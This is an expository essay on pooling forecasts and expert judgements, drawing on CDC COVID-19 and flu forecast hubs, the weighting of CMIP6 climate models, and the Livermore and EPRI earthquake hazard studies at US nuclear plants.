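Epidemic forecasters get feedback faster than economists, because hospitals and health departments report new figures every week. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run FluSight, a public influenza forecasting challenge, since the 2013–14 season. In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up a similar hub for COVID-19. By May 2022 it had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Teams may use any method and any data, but they all forecast the same quantities in the same format.

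Some teams use mechanistic models, which represent infection and immunity directly. The simplest divide the population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered, and calculate how many move from one group to the next each week. Such a model can predict a peak before the data show a slowdown, because infections must fall once too few susceptible people remain. Statistical models extend patterns in past numbers without representing how the disease spreads. Machine-learning models, such as neural networks, fit more complicated patterns, often in several kinds of data. A few teams collect human judgements. Many forecasts mix these approaches, and some are averages of several models.

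Human judges can use knowledge that a model cannot take in. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025) compared experts with a model on the 2024–25 influenza season in Pennsylvania. The experts mentioned a poorly matched vaccine, falling vaccination rates and bird flu. They gave a 25% probability to the share of cases that H3 influenza turned out to cause, while the model gave it 6%. This was only one question in one state, but it shows how a different kind of forecaster might add information.

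### How the hubs combine and score forecasts

For each place and week, a team submits 23 quantiles. Its 90% quantile is the number it believes the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding. The hub combines the teams' forecasts one quantile at a time. If three teams put their 90% quantile at 120, 150 and 400 deaths, the mean is 223 and the median is 150. The COVID-19 hub used the mean until July 2020, then switched to the median, which one extreme forecast cannot move far. FluSight also uses the median, and both hubs' standard forecasts weight every team equally.

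The hubs score forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better. It rewards narrow ranges but penalises those that miss. For a 50% range, the score is the width of the range plus four times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 50% range from 40 to 60 when the outcome is 30. The width is 20 and the penalty is 40, so the score is 60. A range from 25 to 75 would have scored 50. The WIS combines such scores for ranges of different probabilities with the error of the median forecast. A team gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes.

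Teams forecast different places and weeks, some harder to predict than others, so the hubs also calculate a relative WIS. It adjusts for difficulty and compares each model with a baseline that repeats the latest weekly number. A relative WIS of 0.8 means 20% less error than the baseline.

### The combined forecast against its members

Cramer and colleagues evaluated forecasts of COVID-19 deaths up to four weeks ahead. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) did the same for influenza hospital admissions. The combined forecast and the teams' own models had the following relative WIS.

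| | Combined forecast | Most accurate team | Median team | Rank of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, April 2020 to October 2021 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1st of 28 |
| Influenza admissions, 2021–22 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 1.20 | 2nd of 23 |
| Influenza admissions, 2022–23 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 5th of 18 |

The combined forecast was always much better than the median team, but it only narrowly beat the best team on COVID-19 deaths and lost to the best team in both influenza seasons. Its main advantage was consistency. For deaths, it made the best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. It was also the only model to beat the baseline in every location. Its uncertainty ranges were also more accurate. Its 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time and its 50% ranges 53% of the time, whereas three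 teams' 95% ranges contained it only about a third of the time.

A user who knew in advance which team would be best would do better to follow it, but the rankings change from season to season. MOBS-GLEAM, a mechanistic model, was slightly worse than the baseline in 2021–22 and the most accurate model in 2022–23. CMU-TimeSeries, a statistical model, beat the combined forecast in both seasons but was not among the top five in 2023–24. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* reports that the combined forecast came second that season, behind a new model. Influpaint, a machine-learning model, ranked 24th of 27 in the same season and first of 36 in the next (though only 11th by relative WIS). *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) attributes much of the rise to improvements in the model. Mathis and colleagues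 found several kinds of model near both the top and the bottom of the rankings, and could not identify any feature that was reliably associated with accuracy.

The 2024–25 influenza season was harder to forecast than the previous two. Hospital admissions peaked twice and exceeded 50,000 a week, compared with fewer than 30,000 in each of the earlier seasons (*Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*). *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combined forecast for states and territories still had 40% less error than the baseline, and that its 95% ranges contained 91% of outcomes. The paper tested whether unequal weights would have done better.

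Frutos and colleagues combined teams' forecasts using a weighted mean or median, with weights based on each team's scores over the previous two, four or six weeks. In every season, at least one of these six versions beat the unweighted median, but the best version changed from season to season. For national admissions in 2024–25, the weighted mean based on two weeks of scores had 20% less error than the unweighted median. In 2022–23, the same method had more than twice the unweighted median's error, and the weighted means based on four and six weeks had more than three times its error. The weighted median based on six weeks did better than the unweighted median in the first two seasons and worse in the third. Frutos and colleagues suggest keeping the unweighted median until one method proves consistently better.

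### When nearly all the models fail together

The averages over whole seasons hide how forecasts perform in the weeks when they matter most. Cramer and colleagues found that models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, as did the combined forecast. Forecasts of COVID-19 cases did much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) reports that 95% ranges contained fewer than half of the outcomes during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, as Omicron spread, reported cases fell outside the combined forecast's 95% range in most places, even one week ahead.

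Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they follow cases by several weeks, so case counts give an early signal of deaths. Case forecasters have no such signal. Also, only three of the 26 case models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period. If people's reaction to a wave affects when it peaks, most of the models omitted a relevant process, and averaging can't remove the error they share.

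Averaging can also create an error when models differ on timing. Suppose two models both forecast a peak of 1,000 weekly admissions, but two weeks apart. Each forecasts 800 for the week in between and 600 for the other's peak week. The average is 800 in all three weeks, well below the peak that both models forecast. Mathis and colleagues give uncertainty about the timing of peaks as one reason combined forecasts lag behind steep rises and falls.

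Influenza surged unusually early in the autumn of 2022. In the worst weeks, FluSight's 95% ranges contained only 29% of outcomes one week ahead and 15% four weeks ahead. Between October and January, only one model's 95% ranges contained more than 80% of outcomes, and that model used human judgement. This is only weak evidence that judgement helps when past data are a poor guide. The team submitted too few forecasts for the season's ranking, and a forecaster can achieve high coverage by giving wide ranges.

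The problem returned in the 2025–26 season. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) gave a combined forecast from 30 modelling groups, with a likely range of 5,400 to 26,800 admissions for the week ending 27 December. Hospitals admitted about 33,300 flu patients that week, according to KSL's *CDC says 2025-26 flu season 'moderately severe' as cases hit 11 million*. A variant called subclade K made up about 90% of the H3N2 influenza viruses that the CDC had analysed since late September. The agency acknowledged in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) that accuracy had again declined during rapid changes.

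The CDC had also published a broader outlook for influenza, COVID-19 and other respiratory diseases in August 2025. Its own review, *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, found that the overall peak was within the expected range but that the individual diseases did not behave as experts had expected. Errors in the parts of a total can offset one another, so a roughly correct total is weak evidence that the models behind it are good.

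### What each model adds

Averaging forecasts from dozens of teams and several kinds of model removed far less error than might be expected. To find out why, Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, examined the errors of COVID-19 case forecasts. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.60. At that level, averaging 28 equally accurate models removes less error than averaging two whose errors are independent. When Dudley and Eisenberg sorted the models into three groups by the similarity of their errors, the average correlation within groups was 0.82. Some of this correlation comes from surges that nobody could have foreseen. But most teams also used the same reports of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, so models with different methods were less diverse than they seemed.

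Hubs can measure a model's contribution directly by recalculating the combined forecast without it, which checks afterwards whether the model met the earlier condition for adding a forecaster. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) does this for COVID-19 deaths, using an equally weighted mean of each quantile. It also averages each model's contribution over all possible smaller panels, because a model that adds little to a full panel may add a lot to a small one.

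In one of their examples, nine models forecast deaths in Massachusetts for the week ending 25 December 2021, four weeks ahead. CovidAnalytics-DELPHI was the least accurate, with a WIS of 123.4, against 20.4 for Karlen-pypm and 38.5 for UMass-MechBayes, but it contributed the most to the combined forecast. All the other models predicted too few deaths and DELPHI predicted far too many, so including it moved the average toward the truth. Karlen-pypm was much more accurate but contributed less, because its small error was in the same direction as most of the others'.

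Kim and colleagues chose this week with hindsight, and a model that is usually far too high will make the combined forecast worse in most other weeks. Their results for ten models over 109 weeks are therefore better evidence. More accurate models generally improved the combined forecast more, and the least accurate one worsened it most, but there were exceptions. MOBS-GLEAM had a better average WIS (45.8) than USC-SI_kJalpha (51.7), yet leaving it out would have improved the combined forecast's average WIS by 0.21, whereas leaving out USC-SI_kJalpha would have worsened it by the same amount. A likely reason is that the panel also included DeepGLEAM, a machine-learning model built on GLEAM, which already supplied much of the same information as MOBS-GLEAM.

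Five of the ten models made the full panel's forecast worse on average, but only two did so when their effects were averaged over smaller panels as well. Adding a model that differed from the others therefore did not always improve the forecast. Dudley and Eisenberg recommend that hubs publish each model's contribution alongside its own accuracy, since teams that compete only on accuracy have little reason to try something different. The R software package *modelimportance* (2026) calculates these contributions.

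### Keeping disagreement visible or averaging it away

A hub that averages quantiles gets a different result from one that averages probabilities. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference with two bell-shaped forecasts of case numbers. One has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the other has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5. Averaging their quantiles gives a single bell curve with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5. Averaging their probabilities, which is the linear pool described earlier, gives the same mean but a standard deviation of about 12.7, with a hump near each forecast's mean.

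The choice of averaging method affects decisions. If a clinic can cope with 125 cases, the first model gives a 0.6% chance of exceeding that number and the second gives 16%. The linear pool averages these probabilities to about 8%, while averaging quantiles gives only about 2%. Averaging quantiles treats the models as noisy versions of one correct forecast, so their disagreement should cancel out, whereas the linear pool counts that disagreement as part of the risk because each model describes what might really happen.

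Howerton and colleagues tested quantile averaging and the linear pool on simulated outbreaks in a population of 1,000. Two models assumed that immunity lasts and two that it wears off, so that people can catch the disease again. If immunity lasts, the year's total can't exceed 1,000 cases. If it wears off, the outbreak either dies out after the first wave or continues and causes 1,500 to 2,000 cases. Averaging quantiles produced a forecast with a hump between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, a range that is unlikely under either theory. The linear pool scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes.

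For the highest number of cases in a single week, by contrast, averaging quantiles scored better on 54% of outcomes, and on 71% when the disease's true speed of spread was the average of the models' assumptions. The largest wave comes before immunity has time to wear off, so the dispute about immunity hardly matters and the models differ mainly in how fast they assume the disease spreads. In all these simulations the truth lay within the range of the models' assumptions, which may not be true in a real epidemic.

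The linear pool therefore suits rival theories that predict different outcomes, while averaging quantiles suits models that share a theory and differ through small estimation errors. Using the linear pool for models that share a theory exaggerates the chance of extreme outcomes and may lead officials to take drastic measures needlessly, while averaging quantiles across rival theories can leave them unprepared for such outcomes. The linear pool's extra width is a drawback if the models are well calibrated, but it can help correct them if they are overconfident, as most epidemic models are.

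The choice between averaging quantiles and averaging probabilities matters less in practice because the hubs use medians, and the median of the quantiles is usually the same as the median of the probabilities. But both medians discard outlying forecasts, which may come from a mistake in the data or from the only team with the right theory. Some panels contain both kinds of disagreement, with several versions of each theory. Howerton and colleagues note that such a panel may need one method within each group of similar models and the other between groups.

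## Climate models that warm too fast and the case for unequal weights

Researchers can score an epidemic forecast within weeks, but they can't score a climate forecast for 2100 in time to use the result. But because climate models are computer programs, researchers can run them over past decades, compare the output with observations, and inspect the code to see which models share parts.

A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid and calculates how energy, air and water move between the cells. Modellers have to approximate processes smaller than a cell, such as cloud formation, and different groups do so differently. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) asks groups around the world to run the same experiments, which makes their results comparable. Its sixth phase, CMIP6, supplied the models for the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change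 (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

The most important difference between the models is their climate sensitivity, or how much they warm when carbon dioxide doubles. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming once the climate has fully adjusted, which takes centuries or longer. The transient climate response is the warming when carbon dioxide reaches double its starting level after rising by 1% a year for about 70 years. It is lower because the oceans are still taking up heat, and it is the better guide to warming this century.

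For years the IPCC weighted all climate models equally, using their mean as its best estimate and their spread as the uncertainty range. In Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2022), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues say they think this practice, known as "model democracy", produced reasonable ranges largely because the models' sensitivities were in line with other evidence. Palm notes in *Climate simulations* (2022) that the mean had also historically outperformed every individual model.

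### Models with common ancestors

One objection to equal weights is that many of the models are related. Modelling groups borrow ideas, code and whole components from one another, and some models began as copies of others. Reto Knutti and colleagues showed this for earlier generations of models by drawing a family tree based on similarities in their output. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, drew a similar tree for 33 CMIP6 models. They compared the models' maps of average temperature and air pressure from 1980 to 2014 and grouped the models whose maps were most alike. Models with a common origin or shared components always fell in the same group.

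The names of models and institutions are a poor guide to these relationships. The German model MPI-ESM1-2-HR shares its atmospheric component with another German model and a Chinese one, and a second Chinese model uses an older version. Someone who counted institutions would treat these four models as independent. But two Japanese models from the same centre, MIROC6 and MIROC-ES2L, were very unlike each other and even less like the rest.

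Equal weighting counts a component several times if several groups have copied it. The copies' results also tend to be too similar, like the forecasts of the earlier panel of experts who shared a theory.

### Too many hot models

The other objection is that some models reproduce the past badly. CMIP6 models represent clouds and ice in more detail than earlier models, but making a component more realistic can change a model's sensitivity unpredictably. For decades, most models had an equilibrium sensitivity between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. At least 14 of the first 40 or so CMIP6 models were above 4.5°C, according to E&E News' *Climate models got hotter. Why they might be overshooting*.

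In the fuller set of CMIP6 models that Hausfather and colleagues counted, 18% had a sensitivity above 5°C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous generation. A review of temperature records, ancient climates and physical processes had put the 90% range for sensitivity at 2.2°C to 4.9°C, which implies about a 5% chance that the true value is above 5°C. Weighting the models equally would put that chance at 18%, more than three times as high. Many of the hot models also reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age had trouble with that too.

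The hot models raise the average. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* reports that the CMIP6 mean warmed about 25% faster than the real world over the past 55 years. For 2100, the plain mean is 0.2°C to 0.7°C higher than the IPCC's adjusted projections, depending on the emissions scenario.

### How the IPCC adjusted its projections

The caption of the IPCC's *Figure 4.11* explains how the 2021 report produced its final projections. The IPCC started with the range of warming across the CMIP6 models and applied three published methods that use observations to narrow it. One of them, *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming*, gives more weight to model runs whose warming trend from 1970 to 2014 was realistic and distinct from that of other runs. The IPCC then averaged the three narrowed ranges. Separately, it ran an emulator, a very simple climate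 model that users can set to any sensitivity, using the sensitivity range that the report had derived from several kinds of evidence. The final projections combine the averaged range with the emulator's.

The IPCC therefore stopped weighting the models equally, though it still gave equal weight to each method. All three methods relied on the record of recent warming, so if that record was unrepresentative, averaging their results could not correct the error.

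### A formula for fit and distinctness

Brunner and colleagues give each model a weight that depends on how well it fits observations and how much it differs from the other models. The weight of model i is

wᵢ = exp[−(Dᵢ/σ_D)²] / (1 + Σ exp[−(Sᵢⱼ/σ_S)²])

where the sum runs over every other model j. Dᵢ is the distance between the model's output and observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. The constants σ_D and σ_S set how quickly the two effects fade with distance. Dividing each weight by the total makes the weights add up to one.

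The numerator increases with fit. It is 1 for a model that matches observations perfectly, 0.37 at distance σ_D, and less than 0.02 at twice that distance. The denominator reduces the weight of models that resemble others in the set. For a model unlike any other, it is close to 1 and leaves the weight almost unchanged. If the set also contains one exact copy of such a model, the distance between the two is zero, the denominator for each becomes 2, and together they get the weight of one model.

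Half of a model's distance from observations comes from its temperature trend between 1980 and 2014. The other half comes from the geographical patterns of temperature and air pressure and how much both vary from year to year. The trend is the best single predictor of a model's future warming, but natural fluctuations affect it so strongly that two runs of the same model can differ about as much as two different models do. Including the other measures makes it less likely that a model gets a high weight by luck.

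Climate scientists can't quickly check a weighting method against outcomes, as epidemic hubs can with next month's figures, so Brunner and colleagues treated each model in turn as the real world and weighted the others by how well they fit it. They then chose the strongest weighting at which the 80% range for future warming still contained the warming in the model treated as real 80% of the time.

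With real observations, the best-fitting model received about four times an equal share of the weight, and the three worst received less than a twentieth of an equal share. Every model with a transient response above 2.5°C received less than an equal share. In a scenario with very high emissions, the weighting lowered the mean projected warming from 1995–2014 to 2081–2100 from 4.1°C to 3.7°C.

A second test treated each of 27 models from the previous generation in turn as the real world. Weighting improved the forecasts by about 17% on average but made them worse in about 15% of cases. When the model MIROC-ESM was used as the real world, for example, its past pointed to less warming than the plain mean, but it later warmed more than that mean. Neither test can detect an error that all the models share, because both use models in place of the real world.

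### The 2022 warning and its remedies

The IPCC's adjusted projections cover only global averages. Researchers who study harvests, floods or heatwaves need local and daily figures, which they have to take directly from the models. In May 2022, Hausfather and four colleagues warned in *Nature* that many such studies were using the plain CMIP6 average and would exaggerate the likely effects of climate change. They said findings of climate change "worse than we thought" were often due to the hot models. Small selections of models can make the problem worse. ISIMIP, a project that supplies climate data for impact studies, had two hot models among its main five, which gave them 40% of the weight in a plain average. Its *Too Hot To Be True* (2022) discusses the problem.

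Hausfather and colleagues proposed a simple screen that keeps only models with a transient climate response between 1.4°C and 2.2°C, the IPCC's likely range. This discards about 40% of the models and closely reproduces the IPCC's global projections. But it also discards whatever the hot models get right about outcomes that have little to do with climate sensitivity, such as future drought in the American Southwest, which is very uncertain. The hot models are also useful for studying unlikely but severe outcomes.

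Their other proposal keeps all the models. To study heatwaves at 2°C of warming, researchers can use the years in which each model reaches 2°C, whenever those years come. They can then use other evidence to estimate how fast the planet will warm. This is the same remedy as in the earlier example of the two central bankers.

### New evidence for the hot models

The screen works only if the IPCC's range for the transient response is right. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* that the range is too low. Knutti co-wrote both this paper and the one by Brunner and colleagues.

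Models that simulate more past warming also simulate more future warming. Earlier studies fitted a line to this relationship and read off the transient response that corresponded to the observed trend. Almost all of these studies excluded the fastest-warming models. But the eastern Pacific cooled over the period of the observed trend, whereas most models simulate warming there, and the cooling held down global temperatures. Gyuleva and colleagues used a statistical model to remove the effect of such fluctuations and extended the record to 2024. They conclude that estimates based on trends ending in 2014 were about 0.3°C too low.

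They also used satellite measurements of the energy that enters and leaves the atmosphere, which began in 2001. The net imbalance has grown at a similar rate in most models, but the split between absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat differs. Both increase faster in more sensitive models, and the observed split is closer to the split in those models.

| Evidence | Best estimate of the transient response | 90% range |
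|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2021 | 1.8°C | 1.2–2.4°C |
| Surface temperature trend, 1981–2024, unfiltered | 1.7°C | 1.2–2.2°C |
| Satellite energy trends, 2001–2024, unfiltered | 2.4°C | 1.8–3.0°C |

No model reproduces both of the observed trends behind the last two rows. But when Gyuleva and colleagues used only filtered temperatures from 2001 to 2024, the estimate from surface temperature rose to 2.0°C, and one family of models matched both trends. Their revised range of 1.9°C to 2.6°C is where the temperature and satellite ranges overlap. *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) gives their best estimate as 2.25°C, just above the upper limit of the 2022 screen. A researcher who applied the screen would therefore discard every model at or above that estimate, and would also keep models that the new range excludes.

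The new range is not yet settled. The link between the satellite trends and future warming comes from the models, and there is only one satellite record of this kind. Aris reports that Gyuleva wants more evidence from other sources, and that the climate scientist Drew Shindell was not yet convinced that radiation trends are a good way to judge models. But other researchers have reached similar conclusions. CICERO's *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* describes a comparison of 37 models in which the low-sensitivity models fitted the satellite data less well. SciTechDaily's *Could Climate Change Be Worse Than We Thought?* reports that a Swiss team rated models by their sea surface temperatures and found about a third to be both realistic and highly sensitive.

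Different weighting schemes can move the average in opposite directions. Brunner and colleagues' scheme lowered projected warming, whereas *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026), which weights models by how probable they make the observed temperatures, produces projections above the plain CMIP6 average. Unequal weights can therefore add error if they are based on the wrong measure or an unusual period.

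This may help explain why equal weighting persists. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) reports that it is still the prevailing practice despite growing evidence against it, and that scientists have not agreed on a general way to use observations of the present climate to constrain projections. A model's rank also varies considerably with the variable researchers use to judge it.

The next generation of models, CMIP7, is now arriving. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Guest post*, expect more than 30 modelling centres to take part. Simulations of the past will run to 2021 instead of 2014, so comparisons with observed warming should depend less on the years when the Pacific held temperatures down. A new tool will also speed up comparisons with observations. EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026) describes a November seminar on some of the first results, but it is too early to say whether the new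 models warm as fast as the last ones.

### What agreement between models is worth

CMIP6 models disagree about how much the planet will warm, but all of them have a transient climate response above 1°C. Every model is simplified and false in some respects, which raises the question of whether their agreement is still evidence that the shared result is true.

The ecologist Richard Levins argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that agreement among models can be evidence for a result, even though each model is simplified. A single model might give a result only because of its simplifications. But if several models share a central assumption, simplify everything else differently and still give the same result, the result probably comes from the central assumption. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Climate models share the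 physics of how carbon dioxide traps heat and differ in how they treat clouds and oceans. By this argument, their agreement suggests that the warming doesn't depend on any one treatment of clouds.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that this conclusion needs more than agreement. If one of the models is true, anything they all imply is true. But if all of them are false, a shared result may come from a false assumption they have in common. Levins replied that the central assumption needs support from observation, and that the variations should cover the plausible alternatives. The physics of carbon dioxide meets the first condition very well. The second is harder to meet, because CMIP takes whatever models the groups submit, and nobody selected them to cover the plausible ways of representing clouds.

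Agreement among models is weaker evidence when they share assumptions. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of three models would support it with a probability of 90% if it were true and 30% if it were false. If the models err independently, their agreement raises the probability of the claim to about 96%. If they all use the same cloud code and always give the same answer, they count as one model, and the probability rises only to 75%.

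The agreement among the studies that excluded the hot models may be misleading. They used different statistical methods, but most relied on warming over roughly the same decades and on models that failed to reproduce the same cooling in the Pacific. If Gyuleva and colleagues are right, the studies agreed partly because they shared an error.

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker examined whether agreement among climate models makes their shared answer likely to be right. A model can be wrong in some respects and still give the right answer to a particular question, such as whether warming will exceed 2°C. If all the models in a set give the same answer, and it is likely that at least one of them is right, then that answer is likely to be right. Scientists could defend the assumption that at least one is likely to be right by showing that similar sets of models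 had a good record on similar questions, or that the set covers the plausible models well enough. Parker concluded that they could not yet do either for climate models. Agreement could still raise confidence somewhat if models were more likely to agree on a result when it is true than when it is false, but that also needs an argument.

A good fit to the past cannot make up for the missing record. Modellers often adjust their models to match observations, so some of the fit is built in. Gyuleva and colleagues suspect this is why the models agree so well on the net energy imbalance but still differ widely on sunlight and outgoing heat. Errors can also cancel out. A model that is too sensitive to carbon dioxide can still match past warming if it also overestimates the cooling effect of air pollution, but it will warm too fast once the air gets cleaner. Some processes that will matter in a hotter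 world may also have had little effect so far.

Tests that modellers did not tune their models to pass are therefore more informative than a close match to the temperature record. Evidence from the last ice age is valuable for a similar reason. Its uncertainties have little to do with conditions in the Pacific between 1981 and 2014, so if it agreed with the satellite data, that would count for more than if another model with familiar components did.

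## Earthquake risk at American nuclear plants and the fifth ground-motion expert

Engineers who design a nuclear plant need to know how hard the ground could shake in an event that may come once in several thousand years. Seismometers have existed for little more than a century, so nobody can check such an estimate against observations the way climate scientists can compare their models with decades of observed warming. Researchers can test only some of its ingredients against recorded earthquakes. In the 1980s, two groups estimated the hazard at the same American plants and got very different means, in good part because of one expert's model.

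### From faults to shaking

A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates the annual probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. Engineers usually express the strength as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) describes the three-step calculation.

Analysts first map the sources of earthquakes, which are either known faults or wider zones where an earthquake is equally likely to start anywhere. They then estimate how often each source produces earthquakes of each size. The usual rule is log₁₀N = a − bM, where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more. The constant a reflects how active the source is, and b reflects how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. Finally, a ground-motion model predicts how hard the site will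 shake, given an earthquake's magnitude and distance. Shaking weakens with distance, which seismologists call attenuation. The model gives a range of values because two earthquakes of the same size and distance seldom shake a site equally.

The annual rate at which shaking exceeds a strength x is then

λ(x) = Σ νᵢ pᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over the sources. For source i, νᵢ is the yearly number of earthquakes above some minimum magnitude, and pᵢ(x) is the fraction of them that shake the site harder than x. When the rate is small, it is practically equal to the annual probability. Suppose that a source produces such an earthquake every 50 years, and that one in 200 of them shakes the site harder than 0.2g. The annual probability is 0.02 × 0.005, or one in 10,000. If another expert's ground-motion model puts the fraction at one in 20, the probability is ten times as high.

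Experts' theories matter at every step, especially in the eastern United States, where large earthquakes are rare and their causes poorly understood. Each combination of a source map, a set of rates and a ground-motion model produces its own hazard curve, which gives the annual probability of exceeding each strength of shaking. Analysts report the mean, the median and other percentiles of these curves. Each curve already includes the random variation between earthquakes, so the differences between curves reflect what the experts don't know.

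### Two studies of the same plants

The National Research Council's *Introduction* to its review of the work by Budnitz and colleagues explains how the two studies came about. The US Geological Survey had advised that an earthquake like the one in Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 could happen again there or elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American plants, sponsored a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study of 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, did its own study of most of the same sites.

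Livermore questioned its experts one by one and combined their answers afterwards. Its ground-motion experts assigned weights to a set of models and had little discussion with one another or with the analysts. EPRI put its earth scientists into teams to judge earthquake sources and rates. For ground motion, it relied on the joint judgement of a few analysts at one consulting company, who held workshops, chose three models and weighted them.

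The two studies ranked the sites in much the same order, but Livermore's mean hazards were consistently higher, in some cases by orders of magnitude. The medians generally differed by less than a factor of two. Both sets of calculations gave similar results when analysts used identical inputs, so the disagreement came from the experts' inputs. A Livermore comparison in 1987 traced it to different minimum magnitudes, different ground-motion models, and a correction for local soil that only Livermore had made. But this did not explain why competent people with similar data had chosen such different inputs.

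The disagreement had practical consequences because the US Department of Energy, which runs nuclear sites of its own, had to base its seismic safety goals on mean estimates. A working group examined both studies for the department's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992) and concluded that neither mean was reliable enough to use. The department noted that Livermore's mean generally lay above the 85th percentile of its own curves. At Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina, the mean depended heavily on curves above about the 90th percentile. When Livermore began to revise its results for that site, the mean probability of exceeding 0.20g fell to about an eighth of its earlier value.

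### The fifth expert's model

Livermore had five ground-motion experts, whom the reports identify only by number. The fifth expert's model dominated the upper part of the results, especially for plants built on rock. The Department of Energy recorded two technical complaints about it, both from outside consultants who had compared the studies.

One complaint was about how the expert had built the model. Few instruments had recorded strong shaking in the East, but there were many historical reports of intensity, a scale that describes damage and what people felt. Both kinds of evidence existed for western earthquakes, so the expert used western ground-motion data to develop an intensity-based model for the East. The consultants questioned the assumptions and methods behind this. A relationship between damage and acceleration that holds in California may not hold in the East, where the crust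 transmits shaking differently. The other complaint was that the model fitted the existing eastern records of strong shaking less well than the models the other experts had chosen.

The Department of Energy's working group compared Livermore's results with and without this expert. The table gives typical values at 0.20g. The last two rows are estimates that assume the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

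| | EPRI | Livermore, all five experts | Livermore without the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85th percentile divided by median | 3.5 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| Livermore median divided by EPRI median, all sites | | 1.67 | 1.06 |
| The same, rock sites only | | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| The same, soil sites only | | 1.68 | 1.24 |
| Mean divided by median (estimated) | 2.1 | 15 | 6.1 |
| Livermore mean divided by EPRI mean (estimated) | | 12 | 3.1 |

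Without the fifth expert, the two studies' medians are nearly equal at a typical site, and the estimated gap between their means shrinks from a factor of 12 to a factor of 3. The estimate assumes lognormal distributions, and the real ones were not exactly lognormal. However, it reproduces the finding that Livermore's mean lay above its 85th percentile when all five experts were included.

The mean moved much more than the median because one extreme answer can dominate a mean, which is why the COVID-19 hub switched to medians. Suppose five experts put the annual probability of some level of shaking at 2, 3, 4, 6 and 60 in 100,000. The median is 4 and the mean is 15, with four-fifths of the mean coming from the fifth expert. Without that expert's answer, the mean falls to 3.75 and the median to 3.5.

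In the real study the median fell by about a third, because each expert's answers covered a wide range. If the fifth expert's curves had made up the whole top fifth of the set, the median of all the curves would have been the 62.5th percentile of the other four experts' curves. Removing the fifth expert can therefore lower the median at most from the 62.5th to the 50th percentile of those curves, while the fall in the mean has no such limit.

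According to the Department of Energy, Livermore's own analysts thought that some combinations of assumptions were true outliers and that this made the mean a relatively poor basis for comparing sites. Savy, a Livermore scientist, recommended the median estimates for a design review of a fusion reactor at Princeton. But a median can hide a well-founded high estimate, as it can in epidemic forecasts.

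The fifth expert was only part of the reason for the disagreement. Even without that expert, Livermore's 85th percentile was about seven times its median, twice EPRI's ratio. Livermore's experts had also given much wider ranges for how often earthquakes occur. EPRI's narrower results were not necessarily better. Some of its teams may have put earthquake rates too low compared with the historical record, and at some sites they assumed that the surrounding zone would have no earthquakes above magnitude 5. EPRI also used only three ground-motion models, all from one group of analysts, so it may have understated the uncertainty in ground motion.

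While writing the standard, the working group left the fifth expert out of one draft and put the expert back in a later one, to err on the side of safety while Livermore and EPRI resolved their differences. Reviewers at Oak Ridge, another of the department's sites, objected that this raised the design acceleration by about 25–40%. They wanted engineers to start from an unbiased estimate because later steps in the evaluation already added safety margins. The final standard left the expert out and applied a correction factor of 1.65 or 1.80 to the two studies' medians to obtain what it called a pseudo-mean.

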